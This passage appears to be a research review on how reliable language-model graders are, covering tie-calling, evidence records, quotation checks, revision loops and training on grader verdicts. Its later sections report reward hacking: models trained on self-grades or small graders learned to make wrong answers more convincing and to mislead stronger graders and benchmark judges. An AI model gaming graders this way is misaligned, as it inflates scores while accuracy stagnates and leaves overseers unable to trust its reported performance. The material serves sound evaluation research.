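| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% | 10.3% |

The evidence record reduced changes from 76–85% to 5–22%. The paper covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

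### How much of the stability comes from ties?

When the graders saw no labels, they called a tie in 82–94% of comparisons with an evidence record and in none with direct verdicts. A grader that calls a tie nearly every time, and keeps those ties, has few other verdicts that could change.

The published rates don't separate changes to ties from changes to other verdicts. Llama picked a winner in 8.3% of comparisons and changed its verdict in 5%. It could have changed as many as 60% or so of its choices between the summaries, not far below the 78% for direct verdicts, or none of them if only ties changed. The low overall rate therefore doesn't show that Llama's preferences between the summaries had become stable.

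If both sets of figures come from the same comparisons, some of Gemma's ties were unstable. Gemma changed 22% of its verdicts after seeing the true labels but had originally picked a winner in only 7.7% of comparisons, so it must have switched from a tie to a preference in at least 14.3%. Qwen and Zephyr must also have changed some ties to preferences.

The ties were mostly right. Two people compared the summaries for 100 documents, and one judged 94 of the pairs to be ties while the other judged 92. According to the paper, a grader giving a direct verdict couldn't abstain, but the printed prompt lists "Tie" as an option. If the graders had that option and never used it, the evidence record corrected a serious fault.

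Graders that considered the criteria first called ties in 71–84% of comparisons without labels but in only 7–21% with the swapped labels, so a tendency to call ties doesn't by itself stop labels from influencing verdicts. With an evidence record, the tie rate barely changed when labels were added. This is the best evidence that the record reduced the labels' influence.

It doesn't show that the graders had become more discerning, because a grader that called a tie by default would also ignore the labels. A good test would be to plant a false statement in one summary of each pair. A discerning grader should then stop calling ties and choose the summary without the false statement.

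When giving direct verdicts, Mistral and Zephyr chose the same candidate in all 1,000 comparisons with the true labels, and again with the swapped ones. Yet they changed 76% and 82% of their verdicts, respectively, when the true labels followed the swapped ones. If these tests used the same pairs, the labels can't explain the changes. The graders may have reacted to being corrected, much as models change their answers when a user rebuts them.

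### Deciding from the record alone

Singh went further by hiding the answers from the call that gave the verdict. In the "evidence lock" protocol, one call read the question and both answers and listed strengths, errors and evidence without naming a winner. A second call saw only this record and chose A, B or a tie. In the "pointwise lock" protocol, two calls each assessed one answer without seeing the other, and a third call compared the assessments.

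Each grader judged each pair in both orders under all four protocols, which gave 24,000 judgements. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Claude and the second is for GPT-5. The order figures for the structured and pointwise protocols are calculated from the published differences.

| Protocol | Agreement with people | Verdict changed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3%, 75.8% | 10.9%, 8.3% |
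| Structured, one call | 76.0%, 75.6% | 9.4%, 7.8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7%, 70.0% | 18.9%, 15.9% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3%, 69.2% | 18.6%, 12.7% |

Compared with the structured protocol, the evidence lock reduced agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). Verdicts also depended more on answer order, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 points for GPT-5. For both graders, agreement was lower with the evidence lock than with the standard protocol on all three datasets.

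Claude also wrote more with the locked protocols, averaging 4,183 tokens per judgement with the evidence lock and 6,825 with the pointwise lock, compared with 1,864 in the structured protocol.

An invented example shows how a record can mislead the final verdict. Two answers explain how to adapt a cake recipe for a smaller tin. Answer A gives the right quantities in a bare list. Answer B gives clear steps but halves the flour twice. The record includes A's terseness and B's clarity but not the flour mistake. A grader given only the record will probably choose B and cannot discover the mistake, which it might notice if it could still see the answers.

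This is the same problem as missing source material, except that the grader has its own notes in place of the source. It has to choose what to write down during the first call, before anyone knows which details will matter.

Singh suggests this loss of information as the explanation but doesn't claim to have isolated its effect. The locked protocols made four changes at once: they added a call, froze the record, separated the search for evidence from the decision, and removed the answers. Any of these could have contributed.

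### Why the two results can both hold

*Faithful or Fabricated?* suggests that an evidence record helps, whereas Singh found that it hurts. But the graders in the two studies had access to different material. The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference tells the grader to use only its notes when scoring, but it still contains the document and both labelled summaries, so the grader can look back at them. Singh's evidence lock made it impossible for the grader to look back at the source material.

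The studies also differ in that one measured whether verdicts changed when labels changed, and the other measured agreement with people's choices. A grader that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict, and it would be right about most of the paraphrased summaries. But it would score zero on Singh's pairs, because people had picked a winner in every one. Singh's paper doesn't report how often each protocol produced ties, so we can't tell how much ties lowered agreement.

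Even the results on stability are compatible, because a fixed record can protect a grader's verdict from information that arrives later, but not from whatever influenced the record. The notes should already have been fixed when the true labels were revealed, so the labels couldn't change them. Swapping the answers, however, made the first call write a new record, and the order of the answers could affect what it wrote.

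The two studies also used different graders, and neither tested the other's. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters may need a procedure that makes them examine the text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may examine it without one.

Singh recommends giving the final grader both the record and the original answers, and letting it correct the record. The study didn't test this combination. A useful experiment would keep the number of calls constant and vary only whether the last call includes the original answers.

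### Checking quotations with a program

A program can check whether a quotation is real by searching for its exact words in an archived copy of the source. Walters and colleagues did this when grading whether the pages that models cited supported the models' answers, and they also used code for everything else that fixed rules could decide.

When the rules couldn't settle a case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked through the archived page for the relevant statement. It had to support each finding with an exact quotation, which code then checked against the page. The model didn't see the reply under review, so the reply's argument couldn't persuade it. Hiding the reply may protect against persuasive reasoning better than requiring a quotation does.

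The model could pass a citation but not reject one. If it found a problem, such as no support on the page, or if code couldn't find its quotation, a person reviewed the case. The researchers marked 4,108 of the more than 30,000 replies by hand.

This division of labour suits a study of bad citations, which were so rare that even a few false accusations would have distorted the results. But it also means that any mistake the model makes on its own is a false pass, so the researchers had a person recheck a sample of its passes without seeing its verdicts. The person agreed with 181 of 194. An operator worried mainly about persuasive wrong answers might have people check more of the passes.

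Exact matching would have caught at least one mistake described earlier, in which graders credited a Thai bar exam essay with citing Section 1023. The graders would have had to quote the citation, and a search for that quotation would have found nothing in the published translation. But invented quotations may not be the main problem, since they were too rare to analyse in the study by Walters and colleagues.

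### Real quotations that don't support the claim

Suppose the coding agent in the earlier example, which claimed that all 212 tests pass, ran them only before it edited the code. The grader accepts the claim and quotes the line "212 passed" from the agent's log. A program confirms that the line is in the log, but the line shows only that the code passed before the fix.

The checker needs the rest of the log to see when the tests ran. If it compared only the quotation with the claim, it would miss the problem, because "212 passed" does seem to support "all 212 tests pass".

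*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about citations in answers based on retrieved passages. Earlier automatic metrics mostly test whether the cited passage implies the statement. A passage can pass this test and still be a poor source, like a science-fiction film script cited for the concept of inertia when a physics book was available. Citing a partly relevant passage also deserves some credit if it was the best one available. To judge either case, the checker has to see the passages that the answer didn't cite.

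Human annotators assessed 1,200 answers, each based on 10 retrieved passages. They read all the passages, decided where each statement came from, proposed changes to its citations and rated them from 1 to 5. They kept existing citations in 67.8% of their decisions, added missing evidence in 11.3%, removed a misleading citation in 6.9%, and added a more credible source in 6.7%.

The table shows how closely three automatic metrics matched people's ratings of individual statements.

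| Metric | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall (cited passages only) | T5-XXL | 0.41 |
| LQAC recall (also based on support) | GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| CiteEval-Auto (all passages, question and answer) | GPT-4o, with a statistical adjustment | 0.73 |

Much of the improvement over AutoAIS may come from a stronger model, so the comparison with LQAC is fairer. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better with any of the methods.

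Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o rated citations more accurately when it first proposed specific corrections than when it rated them directly or reasoned step by step. The corrections served as a kind of evidence record, and the model could still see all the passages when it gave its rating. This offers some support for combining an evidence record with full access to the passages, although GPT-4o was rating citations, not whole answers.

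### Did the justification cause the verdict?

A quotation can be real and support the verdict without being the reason for it. The grader may have decided because of a label or a confident tone, then found a passage to support its decision. Walters and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues that makes this distinction for models answering questions. In a test with deliberately altered documents, up to 57% of one open model's citations were rationalisations after the fact.

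*Faithful or Fabricated?* calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the texts that determined the verdict. Since researchers can't observe all of these features, the paper tests a weaker condition, called cue invariance. If X is the texts, C is an irrelevant cue such as a label, and r is the verdict, then

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

The cue shouldn't change the probability of any verdict or, on average, any measurable property of the explanation. A grader that fails this test is responding to something it shouldn't, but passing doesn't prove that its explanations are faithful.

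The paper's evidence about explanations is weaker than its evidence about verdicts. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer in wording to the favoured label than to the other one. The paper treats this as a sign of bias, but explanations unrelated to the labels might also be closer to the favoured one about half the time.

The paper also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same. On its scale, 0 means identical, 0.5 means no similarity, and higher values mean closer to opposite. Scores that high are implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts.

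If the final call sees only the record, its verdict has to depend on the record, which is part of what an operator wants. But the call that wrote the record may already have been biased towards one answer and described it more favourably, even though it was told not to name a winner.

Singh had another model compare Claude's explanations with the reasons people gave for their choices. Claude's explanations included the criterion that decided people's choices in 73.4% of cases with the standard protocol and 65.2% with the evidence lock. The share of cases in which Claude reached the right verdict for the wrong reason rose from 2.6% to 4.3%. People didn't check the other model's labels, so these results are only secondary evidence.

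A direct test would change the grader's record while keeping the answers the same. If a grader rejects an answer and quotes one decisive error, the experimenter could delete that quotation from the record and ask for the verdict again. If the grader still rejected the answer, either other evidence was sufficient or the quotation had never affected the verdict. Repeating the test with records that contain only one reason would help distinguish these explanations.

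For some uses, the cause of a grader's verdict doesn't matter. If a grader rejects a proof and quotes a step that is false, the proof is flawed however the grader found the step, and a person can check the step. The cause matters more when nobody will review the verdicts, because the operator has to predict how the grader will treat the next persuasive answer.

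## What happens when a system is revised or trained on the grader's reports?

When a grader passes a wrong answer, the score is wrong. If a system is trained on that verdict, it is also rewarded for the answer and becomes more likely to write others like it. If a system instead revises its answer to satisfy the grader, a mistaken complaint can lead it to change something that was right.

### When convincing answers earn more than correct ones

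Suppose a model can answer hard questions either by working through the problem and writing brief notes, or by guessing and writing a polished explanation. It earns a reward of 1 when the grader passes the answer and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is the measured pass rate defined at the start. The figures in this example are invented.

| Way of answering | Really correct | True pass rate | False pass rate | Average reward |
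|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work it through | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Guess and explain well | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Guessing gets a higher reward, although it is right a third as often. Training on these rewards would push the model towards guessing. The model's pass rate would rise from 62% towards 75% while its accuracy fell from 60% towards 20%. An operator who watched only the pass rate would think the model was improving.

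Guessing earns more here than working the problem through whenever the grader passes more than about 54% of the wrong guesses. If the grader's pass rates for correct and wrong answers were the same for both methods, working the problem through would always earn more, as long as the grader passed correct answers more often than wrong ones. If a reference answer cut the pass rate for wrong answers to 5% for both methods, working the problem through would earn 0.56 and guessing 0.23.

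### Revising an answer to satisfy the grader

Kumar and colleagues had small open models revise their own answers using feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then scored the revisions with automatic checks instead of another grader. The tasks were factual questions, arithmetic problems, and instructions with requirements that a program can verify, such as length or format. Some models were told to revise without feedback. Others received a true report of what had failed, though for questions and arithmetic they were told only that the answer was wrong.

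| Feedback | Requirements satisfied | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Grader without the required material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Grader with the required material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True report of failures | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, feedback from the grader without the material was worse than no feedback. Models given this feedback fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, while models told only to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. Of the 331 broken requirements, the grader had wrongly reported 185 as failures and hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while changing something else. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the process on 300 of the responses, the share of satisfied requirements fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

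This grader saw only the response, not the task, so its view was more restricted than in most real deployments. In a milder version, it also saw the user's request, but with requirements such as format and length removed, as though the operator had given them separately. Satisfied requirements still fell by 8 points, compared with a fall of 12 when the grader saw only the response. They rose by 6 when the models were only told to revise. Two repeats gave nearly the same result.

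The question-answering test is closer to ordinary use, because the grader saw the question and lacked only the source. Accuracy fell by about four points when the models revised with the grader's feedback and by three when they were only told to revise, so the feedback may not have caused the loss. In arithmetic, being told to revise did the most damage, and the models turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its work by rereading an instruction, but has nothing else to check against once it has finished a calculation.

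### Why the required material is not always enough

Even when Gemini could see the arithmetic problem, only about a fifth of its complaints were correct, and the models using its feedback fixed 23 solutions and broke 29. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results by 7 points on instructions, 16 on questions and 6 on arithmetic when Haiku had the required material. Without the material, its feedback lowered all three, though the loss in arithmetic could be due to chance.

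The benefit therefore depends on whether the complaints are right. Acting only on the most serious complaint from a grader without the material reduced the loss on instructions from 10 points to 4. A score out of five that didn't identify any fault helped less than simply asking for a revision.

Most of this harm came from false complaints rather than false passes. Several fixes for graders swayed by persuasive reasoning work partly by making them stricter, which could make a revision loop worse.

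### Training on a grader without a reference

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens to false passes during training. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each grade-school mathematics question and graded them itself without a reference. Zhou then trained the model to favor the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in training.

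On 1,319 new questions, the share of answers that the model passed rose from 72% to 94%, while its real accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other graders not used in the training also judged the new answers less accurately. These figures come from the most conservative of three runs, and we calculated balanced accuracy from the published rates.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed, before → after training | Balanced accuracy |
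|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% → 91% | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.64 → 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.60 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.69 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all agree | 44% → 55% | 0.66 → 0.54 |

On a smaller set of questions, the original, untrained version of the model also passed more wrong answers, 89% instead of 65%. This means the answers themselves had changed, and the model had not simply become a more lenient grader of its own work. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate hardly moved and accuracy rose by about three points. This suggests that the grader's verdicts, not the training method, caused the inflation.

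The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average, so a preference for length doesn't explain the result. But Zhou didn't grade the same answers with and without their reasoning, so the experiment shows that wrong answers became more convincing, but not how much of the change was in the reasoning.

The conditions also made the problem unusually severe. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Only wrong answers can inflate the pass rate, so the gap between pass rate and real accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model was allowed to reason and got 84% right, the gap after training was about 9 points instead of 74. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

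Simply choosing answers by a grader's verdicts can have a similar effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each coding problem and select one using its own verdicts. As the number of programs to choose from rose from one to 16, the gap between the share of selected programs the model passed and the share that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share that worked barely changed.

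Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended tasks with no answer key. They trained small graders to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, then used the small graders to train other models. When a small grader scored without reasoning first, the scores it gave the model being trained kept rising, but the stronger grader's scores for that model began to fall.

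Models trained with graders that reasoned before scoring were also rated highly by the stronger grader, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had learned to mislead it. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, the usual grader for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where one 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A high score from a second grader is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, especially if neither grader can check the answers against anything else.

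### Making the grader answer first

In Zhou's experiment, a grader told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate's when uncertain still passed 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it passed only 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was in view throughout.

Zhou concludes that graders anchor on the candidate's answer. But the grader's own answer was correct 97% of the time here, so the result could reflect weaker anchoring, the benefit of the grader using its own knowledge, or both.

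Zhou also tried this approach in training, with a grader that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer and passed only answers that matched its own. The grader passed none of about 380 wrong answers, and the inflation disappeared, but accuracy didn't improve.

The grader and the candidate were the same model, but the grader was allowed to reason and solved 93% of the problems that way, while the candidate had to answer without reasoning. A grader may lack this advantage elsewhere. On the coding problems, having the grader answer first reduced the inflation for an 8-billion-parameter grader but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

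### Training on grades that use a reference

A reference can replace the grader's own answer, but open-ended requests have many good responses. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents prompts that explain how to use a reference for these requests. The main prompt, RefEval, tells the grader to pick the response that better follows the instruction. The grader has to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. Another prompt, RefMatch, has the grader pick the response more similar to the reference.

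They tested 11 open models on five sets of human preferences, with references that were mostly written by GPT-4o:

| Grading prompt | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Earlier prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| The researchers' own prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompts with a reference | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues report an improvement of 6.8 points over the earlier prompt. The gain over their own prompt without a reference is 5.4 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the reference and its instructions added. Weaker graders usually benefited more. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B barely changed and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse.

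The instruction to discourage extra material could cause errors when a grader checks a single summary. The grader might reject a true statement because the reference omits it, as in the earlier news-summary experiment. The instruction may do less harm when the grader only chooses between two responses, because it applies to both.

The researchers then used these grades in training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, and two smaller models first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five responses per instruction, compared every pair using the reference, and trained on the best and worst. The scores below come from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a model-based grader compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval score, then the Arena-Hard score.

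| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0, 27.1 | 14.4, 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9, 42.2 | 48.8, 56.5 |
| Then rewarding word overlap with the reference (ROUGE) | 56.4, 52.1 | 50.9, 67.4 |
| Or self-grading without a reference | 67.5, 53.8 | 65.1, 71.8 |
| Or self-grading with a reference | 73.1, 58.7 | 70.0, 74.1 |
| Or using ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model | 73.9, 58.6 | 66.8, 72.2 |

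Giving the grader a reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points over self-grading without one. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, could be due to chance. The method did about as well as ArmoRM, which needs preference data from people or other models. With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, Llama still gained 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard over self-grading without a reference.

These results show that references can make training more effective, as measured by the benchmarks. They don't show that convincing errors became rarer, because the final scores also come from model-based graders, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure false passes. The models trained by Liu and colleagues show how misleading such scores can be. Still, the reference helped most with coding and mathematics, where a correct answer should be most useful.

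A grader that checks only the final answer can reward bad reasoning even when its reference is correct. *FAPO* (2025) found that right answers reached through flawed steps were most common early in training and became rarer, but never disappeared. The paper argues that these answers help a model improve quickly at first but can later reinforce unreliable reasoning.

An operator can give the grader the source during training so that it can check more than the answer. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the grader sees a source passage and a rubric, while the model in training sees only the question. Rewards rose on both training questions and new ones, but the same grader scored both sets, and the researchers hadn't yet compared it with people or other graders.

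### Improving the grader along with the candidate

A fixed grader may miss new kinds of mistakes as the candidate improves. *DUET* addresses this by revising the written instructions for both, without changing the models themselves. In each round, the candidate attempts a set of tasks and the grader gives scores and criticism supported by evidence from the work. Another agent then rewrites the grader's instructions in odd rounds and the candidate's in even rounds.

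Access to the work itself keeps the revisions based on evidence. On spreadsheet tasks, the agent that rewrites the instructions has to inspect the files, as the grader can, and compare the grader's report with them. Its prompt includes the line "the grader is evidence, not ground truth". The researchers used correct answers only to choose the best versions and decide when to stop, and they report similar results without using them.

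With Claude Opus 4.8 in all the roles, spreadsheet accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.7%. A program measured accuracy by comparing the cells with a correct workbook, so this is stronger evidence than a grader's score. Two methods that kept the grader fixed reached 81.6% and 82.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on improving the grader. The grader barely improved on spreadsheets, picking the better of two results 72.8% of the time instead of 71.9%. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, spreadsheet accuracy hardly changed.

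A test on financial questions is more relevant to the problem of persuasive reasoning. In each of its 78 pairs of answers, the worse answer had more citations, so a grader that favored answers with more citations would choose wrongly. Revising the grader and the candidate together raised the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the better answer from 67.9% to 75.0%. When the researchers revised only the grader, it reached 68.8%, which suggests that the candidate's changing answers gave the grader new mistakes to learn from.
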